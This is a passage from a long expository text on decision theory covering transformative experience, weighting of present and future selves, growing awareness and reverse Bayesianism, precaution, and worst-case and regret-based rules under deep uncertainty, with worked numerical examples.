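Some values are hard to learn about beforehand even if they never change. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or her sense of who she is. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is both.

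People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that they can't know this until they have a child, and that the value of the experience depends largely on what it is like. They therefore can't assign the utility that an expected-utility calculation needs. She concludes that a choice based on such projections is not rational, whether it is to have a child or to remain childless. She is criticizing this way of deciding, not claiming that parents or childless people have chosen badly.

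Some replies appeal to similar experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about parenthood, and Nathaniel Sharadin points out that many childless people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Paul answers that someone who has learned enough from raising a sibling may already have had the transformative experience.

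Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply that it can be reasonable to choose an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, it is reasonable to look, even if nobody can describe what they saw. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they also argue that partial knowledge of an experience is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable one would find it.

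The future utility then becomes one more unknown. Suppose a woman rates a childless life at 8. From other parents' testimony, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 12 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth 3. The expected utility of parenthood is 8.4, so she should have a child, although she can't imagine what either outcome would feel like.

Sarah Moss has questioned whether testimony can support such probabilities. Suppose that only 40 per cent of parents who hesitated for years end up with a utility of 12. If the woman has also hesitated for years, the expected utility of parenthood falls to 6.6 and she should remain childless. But she may not know which of her characteristics matter, so she may not be able to predict her own outcome even from excellent statistics about parents in general. Moss's argument raises a serious practical problem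 about the inputs to expected-utility theory, but the theory only requires probabilities, and the woman can assign them without knowing that they are well founded.

Paul also objects that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing authentically, because she isn't deciding based on what the life would be like for her. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this seems to leave out the interests of the child, and it doesn't help someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives. Authenticity is also more than expected-utility theory requires, since a person can satisfy all of the theory's axioms while getting her utilities from other people's testimony.

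### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a different problem three decades before Paul's book. She thought that decision theory works for medium-sized decisions, as Newtonian physics works for medium-sized objects. Her 1984–85 essay *Opting* describes a kind of personal decision that is too big for decision theory. Such a decision is likely to transform a person's beliefs and desires, and is impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. The person knows both of these things when deciding, and afterwards keeps judging the life they chose against the one they rejected. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

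We normally judge whether a choice is rational by the person's beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls a rationality base. A big decision replaces one base with another. The person can reason only from her present base and can't foresee the new one. Ullmann-Margalit thinks the usual idea of rational choice, as the best way to satisfy a given set of desires, doesn't fully apply to people who make such decisions, but she doesn't conclude that they are irrational.

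Better forecasts would not solve this problem. *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. His new self approved of the person his old self had disapproved of becoming. In the essay's words, the question is "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Testimony could not have settled whether he chose well, because he had already forecast his new personality correctly.

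### Averaging over present and future selves

Suppose a woman must choose between a diplomatic career, A, and a job in a village school, B. She rates A at 10 and B at 6. Diplomacy would make her value home life more, and she would then rate her life as a diplomat at 4. Teaching would make her more patient, and she would then rate her life as a teacher at 9. She is sure of all these ratings, which are on a common scale.

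Her present values give A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 6, so by those values she should choose A. If each option is instead judged by the values it would produce, A gets 4 and B gets 9, so she should choose B. Both calculations maximise expected utility, but they use different utilities.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. The decision-maker uses her present probabilities, but for each possible outcome she takes a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves would give it. She then maximises the expected value of that average. If we ignore past selves and give the present self a weight of $w$, the two careers score

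$$A:\ 10w+4(1-w)=4+6w \qquad\quad B:\ 6w+9(1-w)=9-3w$$

The scores are equal when $9w=5$, so she should choose A if $w$ is above 5/9 and B if it is below.

| | Present self | Self that the option produces | Average at $w=1/2$ | Average at $w=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (diplomat) | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| B (teacher) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 7 |

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri rates a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. Joining the police would lead her to value conformity more and rate police work at 10, while conservation work would leave her values unchanged. She should join the police if she gives her present self's ratings a weight below 5/7 and her future self's ratings the remaining weight.

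Pettigrew's rule can rank options even when the later self would regret either choice. Another of his characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until her own book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it. The rule ranks the two options by how each self rates the life she actually has.

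#### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to the weights, including whether past selves should count at all and whether distant future selves should count for less. In the diplomat's case, one might weight each self by how long she will exist. If the present self will last two years and the later self 38, $w$ is 0.05 and the woman should teach.

Someone else might give a later self less weight the less it resembles the present one. Pettigrew's formula lets the weights differ between outcomes. If diplomacy would change the woman so much that the future diplomat gets a weight of 0.2, while the more familiar future teacher gets 0.6, then A scores 8.8 and B scores 7.8. Both ways of setting the weights are reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices. The woman also has to choose the weights now, and her later selves may disagree with them too.

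Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Pettigrew makes this comparison deliberately, describing himself in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* as a collective of selves with different values. But members of a collective can usually speak for themselves, whereas the future diplomat doesn't exist yet and never will if the woman becomes a teacher.

#### Comparing the utilities of different selves

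A utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can double the numbers representing the future diplomat's preferences, which raises her rating of A from 4 to 8. A now scores $8+2w$, and the woman should choose it whenever $w$ is above 1/5. The averages are meaningful only if there is a fact about how strongly one self wants things compared with another.

Pettigrew thinks there is such a fact, because strength of desire affects how disappointed people are and what risks they take. The difficulty is measuring it. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position, with that person's preferences, and ranking the results. Paul denies that anyone can do this for the self they would be after a transformative experience, and Pettigrew agrees that it may be too difficult.

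Another method sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Suppose someone rates a lemon ice cream at 0.5 on this scale, and then imagines a new worst outcome, as far below the old one as the best is above it. Her rating of the ice cream rises to 0.75, although she doesn't want it any more than before. Pettigrew rejects this method too. He prefers one that he calls matching intervals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether any of these comparisons succeeds.

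Pettigrew also acknowledges that the recommended choice can depend on how much detail the decision-maker uses to describe the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything any of her possible selves would care about. This is hard for someone who may not know what those selves will be like.

#### Choosing the self that is easiest to please

Suppose the woman has a third option, C, a course of conditioning that would make her delighted with an empty life. She rates it at 2 now but would rate it at 20 afterwards. C scores $20-18w$, which is higher than either career's score for any $w$ below 2/3, so with equal weights she should choose conditioning.

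If we excluded the later self's contentment because conditioning produced it, we would also have to exclude the teacher's patience, which the rule counts even though it would come from her job. Pettigrew has discussed a similar problem with nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without removing options. Defenders of nudges often argue that the people steered later approve, but the nudge may have caused that approval by changing their values.

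Later approval is even weaker evidence when either choice would produce it. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. She prefers to wait, but if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had that child to any other. If she waits, she will presumably feel the same about the later child, so her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now.

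The rule needs some limit on which selves count, and people's wishes about their own values could supply one. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has reason to spend time with a friend who does. The diplomat could refuse conditioning because she doesn't want to become someone who is satisfied by an empty life. This limit works for her, but it also favours her present self. It would also exclude the future preferences of the man who dreaded becoming boring, even though he was content with them after he changed.

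### Binding the later self

Later values also matter because a later self will make later decisions. The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that someone whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer may make a plan and then abandon it, even if she has learned nothing new.

Suppose a man values any delayed reward at half its size. He can have a reward of 6 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. On Monday the rewards are worth 3 and 5 to him, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 6 and 5, so he takes the smaller one. Strotz described two ways to deal with this. The man can precommit on Monday by making it impossible to take the smaller reward on Tuesday. Or he can choose the best plan among those he predicts he will carry out.

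The earlier sections on sequential planning assumed that whoever acted on later news would share the planner's values. In the valley example, waiting for the botanists' report was worth 61 and converting at once was worth 60. Suppose the next government will care only about farmland and will convert the valley whatever the report shows. By the present government's values, waiting is then worth only 50, so the present government should convert now. If it could pass a binding law that allowed conversion only after an unfavourable report, waiting would be worth 61 again.

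Most people would side with the man on Monday, because his Tuesday preference is brief and he will probably regret acting on it. Taking sides is harder when the new values last. Pettigrew's Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expected to inherit a fortune, feared losing his ideals, and told his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he lost them. If the older man really were a different person, the young man would be protecting his ideals from a stranger, but he would also be deciding how that stranger may use the stranger's own property, which is hard to defend as mere prudence.

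### Aspiring to new values

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work towards new values gradually and for reasons. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but she suspects there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and point towards a good the person doesn't yet fully grasp. Callard thinks even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide.

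An aspirant regards her later values as better informed than her present ones. If the future teacher's rating of 9 reflects a better understanding of teaching, the woman has reason to raise her present rating of 6 towards it, as she would if she were learning about a fixed taste. She can also reject conditioning, because it wouldn't teach her to appreciate anything.

This gives her a reason, other than how pleased they will be, to favour some later selves. It doesn't help Fernando, who doesn't want to become a man who would rather leave the money to his children. An aspirant may also be wrong about what she is moving towards. Indoctrinated people, too, may believe they now understand what they used to miss, so a later self's confidence is not enough to show that she has learned something.

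### When the later self cannot go back

If the diplomat can change careers, her later low opinion of diplomacy matters less. Suppose she could leave after a few years to teach, and would then rate her life at 7. Her present self rates this path at 8, between her ratings of the two careers. Choosing A then scores $8w+7(1-w)$, or $7+w$, compared with $4+6w$ if A is permanent.

Being able to leave makes A better when $w$ is below 3/5. Above that, the woman gives her present values so much weight that she would rather make diplomacy permanent, as Fernando might with his donation. So whether she should avoid an irreversible choice depends on the same weights as her choice of career.

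Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people can sometimes turn a big decision into several smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before moving there. This lets them try the new life while they can still leave it. But a series of small steps can also commit someone to a life she never decided on, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. And if the trial changes her values, she may choose to stay for reasons she would have rejected at the start.

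A later self who can still leave is partly protected against mistakes in the weights her earlier self set, because she can act on her own values. If the choice is irreversible, she can't undo it even if she objects, and her values affect the decision only through the weight her earlier self gave them.

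## Possibilities the decision-maker has not thought of

Some decisions go wrong because of a possibility nobody considered. This differs from the case of someone who expects her values to change, since she can at least name the lives she is choosing between. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of the early industrialists, who adopted new ways of making and moving goods without considering that these might change the climate, because the science of the time gave them no idea of a global greenhouse effect. Much of the carbon dioxide from their coal stayed in the air for centuries, so nobody could undo the emissions once people understood their effect.

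### Small worlds and grand worlds

Bayes' rule cannot fill a gap like the industrialists', because it only moves probability among possibilities already on the list. Listing the missing possibility in advance with a probability of zero wouldn't help, because updating multiplies each old probability by some factor, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Savage's theorem assumes a complete list of states, but he knew that real decision-makers work with something cruder. He distinguished the grand world, whose states settle everything that could matter to a person, from the small world she uses for a particular decision. Each small-world state lumps together many grand-world states, so an outcome such as "the valley becomes farmland" is a gamble, since farmland might or might not lead to floods downstream. The small world gives the right answer if the utility assigned to farmland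 is a correct average over such details, but a planner who has never thought of floods can't have included them. *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) examines when the limited model of someone whose awareness is still growing is good enough for the decision she faces.

The decision-maker can't escape the problem by working in the grand world. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, define a state as a full specification of which consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine, and adding a third act instead gives eight. Ten of each give ten billion. A faster computer might cope with that many states, but it couldn't supply acts and consequences that nobody has conceived of. People knew about electricity and explosions long before Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial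 nuclear chain reaction in 1942, but earlier planners could not have listed a chain reaction as a way to produce them.

### Adding a possibility to the list

A decision-maker may think of a new possibility while the decision is still open. Steele and Stefánsson give an example loosely based on a real Australian case of the 1920s. A conservationist can either release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or go on uprooting the cactus by hand. She can't recall the moths once they have spread. Suppose, for illustration, that uprooting has a utility of 4 and that releasing the moth has an expected utility of 6, based on the three possible results she has considered. A colleague then asks whether the moth might eat native plants instead. She hadn't thought of that, and on reflection gives it a probability of 0.2.

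That 0.2 has to come from the other three possibilities. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, each of them shrinks in the same proportion, so for any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

| Result of releasing the moth | Utility | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It eats most of the cactus | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
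| It eats some of the cactus | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| It dies out | −1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| It eats native plants instead | −14 | not listed | 0.20 |

If she later learns that the native plants are safe, ordinary updating returns her probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the rule is Bayes' rule run backwards. Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about preference. The most important axiom for this case is that discovering new states does not change which of two acts a person prefers if both acts have the same results in all those states. This axiom closely resembles Savage's sure-thing principle.

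Releasing the moth now has an expected utility of 2, so the conservationist should keep uprooting. But the rule didn't supply the 0.2. If the new possibility has probability $q$, release is worth $6-20q$, and she should still release the moth if $q$ is below 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism is equally silent about where a person's first probabilities come from. That is a fair defence of the rule as a piece of theory, but it leaves open the number on which her choice depends. (In Australia the moth did eradicate the cactus, though some other imported pest controls turned out badly.)

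### Discoveries that should change the ratios

Reverse Bayesianism may also be wrong about the old possibilities. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. A party would explain what he saw without an affair, so he should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, but under reverse Bayesianism he would keep the old ratio of their probabilities.

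A discovery can have this effect even when it only divides the old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, a filmgoer with poor French and German doesn't know whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely. She then realises that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, and since the owner is simple-minded, she gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.8. If she thinks an easy film is a thriller with probability 0.7 and a difficult one with probability 0.2, the probability of a thriller is now

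$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.6$$

and the ratio of thriller to comedy has moved from 1:1 to 3:2.

A defender could object that the filmgoer already knew about the owner and should have drawn the conclusion earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have, because she lacked the idea that connects the owner's character with the genre. Another defence is that she first adds the new possibilities while keeping the old ratios, and then changes the ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that she could learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages, in which an agent first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to cover it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism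 for the second.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay the same when the discovery is not evidence for one old possibility over another. This makes the rule a reasonable default. The conservationist should depart from it if, for example, the thought of native plants reminds her that the moth is hardy and unlikely to die out.

### A catch-all outcome

Rules for revising beliefs after a discovery are of little use to someone who has already released the moth. She would have done better to allow beforehand for outcomes she had not thought of, for example by adding a catch-all outcome, "something else", with its own probability and utility.

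If a decision-maker's catch-all, "something else", means every possibility she has left out, it is hard to see how she could grasp it. She would need an idea of the complete set of possibilities, from which to subtract those she can describe. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson therefore recommend a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever she suspects she may have missed, so she has no catch-all if she doesn't suspect she has missed anything.

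They apply this to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and many of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might favour it under every possibility she can describe and still refuse it because of the catch-all. Suppose its expected utility over the possibilities she can describe is 10 higher than that of doing without it. If she gives the catch-all a 5 per cent probability, she should refuse if she expects geoengineering to be more than 190 worse than doing without it in that case. At 20 per cent, a difference of more than 40 is enough. Either way she is maximising expected utility, so caution about the unknown doesn't require a different theory.

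She needs some basis for the numbers. Experience may help with the probability, for instance if a fifth of comparable projects have produced surprises. It helps less with the utility, because the next surprise may be unlike the earlier ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) provide axioms under which a person's choices reveal both her probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences she cannot yet imagine. Their result shows that a person with coherent preferences can have such numbers, but it doesn't help a policymaker who has no settled preference and wants to know what the numbers should be. She also can't put everything unknown into one extra outcome, because each possibility she has listed might also divide in ways she hasn't thought of, as the filmgoer's did.

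The catch-all leaves the formula for expected utility unchanged. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, cite the philosopher Richard Bradley's argument that unawareness requires only trivial revisions to the norms of Bayesian rationality that apply at a single moment. The examples so far fit this view, since at each moment the conservationist has probabilities that add up to 1 over the possibilities she knows about and can choose the act with the highest expected utility. The difficulty arises when the list of possibilities changes. Being coherent at every moment also does not protect anyone from a bad list, and the industrialists could have satisfied all of Savage's axioms while using theirs.

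### Precaution based on past surprises

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, propose a way to be cautious about unforeseen possibilities without assigning them probabilities or utilities. People can't foresee a particular surprise, but they can remember that similar decisions have led to surprises before and infer that this one may too. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will be biased towards poorly understood projects.

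Their example concerns a project with a hidden hazard. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and, as far as the planner knows, has an even chance of causing damage of 4, so she values it at 8. Unknown to her, there is a 30 per cent chance that the site has a hazard she has never heard of, in which case the damage, if it happens, will be 80. A study costing 1 would reveal the hazard. On her own model the study couldn't change her decision, so she approves the project without it. Someone who knew everything would calculate the expected value of doing so as

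$$0.7\times 8+0.3\times(10-40)=-3.4$$

The strong form of Grant and Quiggin's principle excludes any plan open to unfavourable surprises if there is a secure alternative. Here that alternative is to reject the project, which is worth 0. The strong form even excludes the study, because a planner who paid for it and found the hazard would be 1 worse off than if she had rejected the project at the start. Grant and Quiggin think this is too conservative. Their modified form allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. The planner can then commission the study and abandon the project if it finds the hazard, a plan worth 0.7 × 8 − 1 = 4.6.

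The performance of each form depends on the chance of the hidden hazard. Approving without a study beats rejection if that chance is below about 21 per cent, and studying first beats rejection if it is below 87.5 per cent. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that the modified form does better than the strong one when an unfavourable surprise has less than a 50 per cent chance. They judge both forms by their expected payoff to someone who knows all the possibilities, and treat precaution as a constraint to apply before maximising expected utility, rather than as an alternative to maximising it.

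The weak point is the inference from past surprises. In their model, experience supports a claim if it has proved true at least once and never proved false. One bad surprise may therefore be enough to support the claim that more are possible, but it shows little about how common they are. The strong form still rules out a plan on that evidence alone. The modified form is easier to defend because it requires only a cheap study and a way to withdraw. It also gives a regulator a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because a developer who expects approval anyway has no reason to look for hazards but may pay for a study if the plan would be rejected without one.

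### Surprises and reversible acts

If the conservationist expects to become aware of more possibilities, she seems to have a reason to prefer acts she can undo. An obvious objection is that surprises can be good as well as bad. Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. The builders didn't know that avoiding coal would also limit climate change, but Steele and Stefánsson now count this benefit among the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

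Good surprises don't simply cancel bad ones, though. Return to the moth before the colleague's question, when releasing it was worth 6 and uprooting 4. Suppose that within a year there is a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that makes release worth 16 and a 20 per cent chance of one that makes it worth −4. Releasing the moth now is still worth 6 on average. If the conservationist waits, she can release it after good news or no news and keep uprooting after bad news, which is worth

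$$0.2\times16+0.2\times4+0.6\times6=7.6$$

before she subtracts the cost of a year's delay. The gain of 1.6 is a quasi-option value, though here the planner can't describe the news in advance. As with the dam, it comes entirely from avoiding the bad result, so waiting would gain nothing if every surprise made release look better. An unforeseen benefit can even favour waiting, if it is a use for the thing she would have destroyed or a better method, such as a chemical that kills only the cactus.

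As with the dam, the argument assumes that the discovery will come whether or not she acts, and that waiting keeps every option open. The second assumption can be false. If the Icelanders had burned coal until they understood the greenhouse effect, they could still have built the plant, but the carbon dioxide would already have been in the air.

Even when both assumptions hold, the conservationist has to compare the loss from delay, which she can estimate, with a gain whose size depends on surprises she can't describe. She should wait if she would lose almost nothing by it, but if she would lose a lot, she again has to put numbers on the catch-all. Solar geoengineering is a harder case because some of its side effects may appear only when governments use it on a global scale, and the warming that continues while they wait may also bring surprises.

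## Worst-case and regret-based rules

A planner may know all the important possibilities but have too little evidence to say how likely each one is. Mogensen and Thorstad take their definition of deep uncertainty from an encyclopaedia of operations research, and it covers both this situation and the worse one in which people know only that they don't know. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for planners who have a list of possibilities but no single probability distribution over it. Most of these rules are based on the worst that could happen, measured either by how bad the result is or by how far it falls short of what another choice would have brought.

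### Deep uncertainty and credal sets

W. E. Walker and colleagues published a scale of uncertainty in 2003. At the mild end, people can describe what they don't know with statistics. Further along, they can describe a range of outcomes but can't give any of them a probability. At the severe end, they don't know that they are ignorant. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level near the mild end for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure. A credal set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with the evidence, represents such a range.

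Suppose the government in the dam example can infer from records of similar rivers only that the chance $p$ of a suitable river is between 30 and 70 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected value is $4p-1$ for building now and $1.5p$ for waiting. The two are equal at $p=0.4$. At $p=0.3$, waiting is better (0.45 against 0.2), and at $p=0.7$, building now is better (1.8 against 1.05). Expected-utility theory ranks the two options at each probability in the range, but gives no ranking when only the range is known.

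The government could accept only those rankings that hold under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such choices objectively rational. By this standard, waiting is better than never building, but the government can't rank building against waiting, and it still has to do one or the other. The paper therefore adds a more cautious standard, "subjective" rationality, which ranks any two options by the lowest expected utility each has across the set.

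### Maximin and its variants

The simplest worst-case rule does without probabilities. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald brought into decision theory in the 1940s, picks the option whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{s}\ u(a,s)$$

where $s$ is a state of the world. It needs a list of states, but only the order of the outcomes matters, so the planner doesn't have to say how much better one outcome is than another.

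| Discount factor 0.5 | Suitable river | Unsuitable river | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At equal odds, a government that maximises expected value should build. Maximin protects against an irreversible loss by ruling out building now, which could lose 1, but it ranks waiting and never building equally. Almost all decision theorists would break that tie in favour of waiting, which is never worse and sometimes better. However, maximin places no value on keeping the dam possible. If anglers offered the government just 0.1 for a binding promise never to build, maximin would favour accepting, because a certain 0.1 beats waiting's worst case of 0.

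The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known example of what maximin implies. A man in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but he would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes:

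$$\alpha\,\min_s u(a,s)+(1-\alpha)\,\max_s u(a,s)$$

In the dam example, this gives $3-4\alpha$ for building and $1.5(1-\alpha)$ for waiting, so the government builds if $\alpha$ is below 0.6. The rule lets the planner choose her degree of pessimism, but she can't determine the right $\alpha$ from evidence about rivers, and the rule still uses only the best and worst outcomes of each option.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), apply the worst case to probabilities instead of outcomes. Their rule gives each option the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in a set $C$, and picks the option for which this is highest:

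$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(a)\big]$$

This rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains one distribution, and the same as maximin if $C$ contains every distribution. With a range of 30 to 70 per cent, the government judges both building and waiting at 30 per cent and waits. If better records raised the lower end above 40 per cent, it would build.

The rule fits a choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and black would both have to be less likely than a half. But if the credal set for red runs from 25 to 75 per cent, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case chance of 25 per cent, compared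 with 50 per cent for the first.

A bettor could also toss a coin to choose the colour, giving her a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the second urn holds. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom, mixing two equally good options in this way never makes things worse. They also weaken the independence axiom, so that adding a common part to two options must preserve their order only if that part has the same value in every state. Someone who follows their rule therefore rejects one of expected utility's axioms, as well as its use of a single probability distribution. They derive $C$ from a person's preferences, so a wide set may reflect her caution as well as a lack of evidence.

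Harsanyi's traveller can now fly, provided that every distribution in his set makes a crash very unlikely. But a single extreme distribution can still determine the choice. If 99 studies of similar rivers estimate the chance of success at 60 per cent and one estimates it at 30, a government that includes all 100 estimates in its set will wait.

### A penalty on distance from a reference model

Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, lets extreme distributions count for less. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, a planner has one reference model $q$ but doesn't fully trust it. She imagines a malevolent opponent who replaces $q$ with a less favourable distribution $p$, and who pays a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

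$$V(a)=\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+\lambda\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\Big\}$$

The sum is the relative entropy of $p$ with respect to $q$, which is zero when the two are the same. A large $\lambda$ penalises departures from $q$ heavily, so the planner nearly maximises expected utility under her own model. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the rule approaches maximin over the states with positive probability under $q$.

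Suppose the government's reference model gives a suitable river a probability of one half. At $\lambda=10$, building scores 0.80 and waiting 0.72, so the government builds. At $\lambda=2$, the scores are 0.13 and 0.61, so it waits. The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 6.8. There, the opponent lowers the probability of a suitable river to 36 per cent if the government builds, but only to 44 per cent if it waits, because an unsuitable river reduces the payoff from building more.

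Hansen and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the distance. The planner then considers every distribution within that limit, so she can build the kind of set that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule needs from a single model. She still has to choose the limit, or $\lambda$. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) proposes making this choice with detection error probabilities, the chance that someone with the available data would confuse the reference model with the feared alternative. With records of only ten similar rivers, a statistician trying to tell a 50 per cent success rate from a 36 per cent one would be wrong about a third of the time, so the fear is reasonable. With a hundred rivers, the error rate would be about 8 per cent, and a planner who still worried about 36 per cent would be harder to defend.

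A planner may also have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) base the penalty on a feared distribution's distance from the nearest of her models. Suppose the government's models put the chance of a suitable river between 45 and 70 per cent. If it trusted that range, it would build under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which values building at 0.80 and waiting at 0.675. If it also feared that the whole range was wrong, with $\lambda=10$, it would wait, because waiting would be valued at 0.65 and building at 0.61.

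More caution isn't always better. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) tested three robust policies in a model of American inflation since the 1970s. They found gains only when they tailored the form of robustness to the problem. The approach that assumed least about how the model might be wrong was too strong.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested measuring the worst case differently. The choice regret of an option in a given state is its shortfall from the best option available in that state. (This is not the learning theorists' cumulative regret.) Minimax regret picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest:

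$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s}\Big[\max_{d}u(d,s)-u(a,s)\Big]$$

If the government builds, its greatest regret is 1, the loss on an unsuitable river. If it waits, its greatest regret is 1.5, the benefit it gives up by building late on a suitable river. So under minimax regret it builds, as it would under expected value at equal odds. Minimax regret gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size, while maximin gives missed gains no weight.

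The rules need quite different inputs.

| Rule | Input besides the payoffs | When the government builds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | One probability of a suitable river | Probability above 0.4 |
| Maximin | List of states | Never |
| Hurwicz | List of states, weight on the worst | Weight below 0.6 |
| Maxmin expected utility | Credal set | Lowest probability above 0.4 |
| Robust control | Reference model (here one half), penalty $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ above about 6.8 |
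| Minimax regret | List of states, full menu of options | Always, with this menu |

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the decision even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose a company offers, today only, to lease the river for a fishery. The lease would lose 2 on a river suitable for the dam and earn 3 on an unsuitable one. The best payoff on an unsuitable river is now 3, so the greatest regret from building rises to 4. The greatest regret is 3 for both waiting and never building, and 5 for the lease. Minimax regret therefore no longer selects building. Waiting is never worse than never building and sometimes better, so the government should wait.

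Expected value can't change in this way. At equal odds the lease is worth 0.5, building is still worth 1, and the government still builds. Maximin doesn't change either, because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on what else is available.

Defenders of minimax regret can accept this. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, want decision theory to improve the results of actual decisions, and don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A government that turns down a fishery worth 3 has lost something it could not have lost before. Still, a minister could delay the dam by finding a company to make an unattractive offer, so a planner who uses the rule has to control who can add options to the menu.

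### Manski's case for minimax regret in planning

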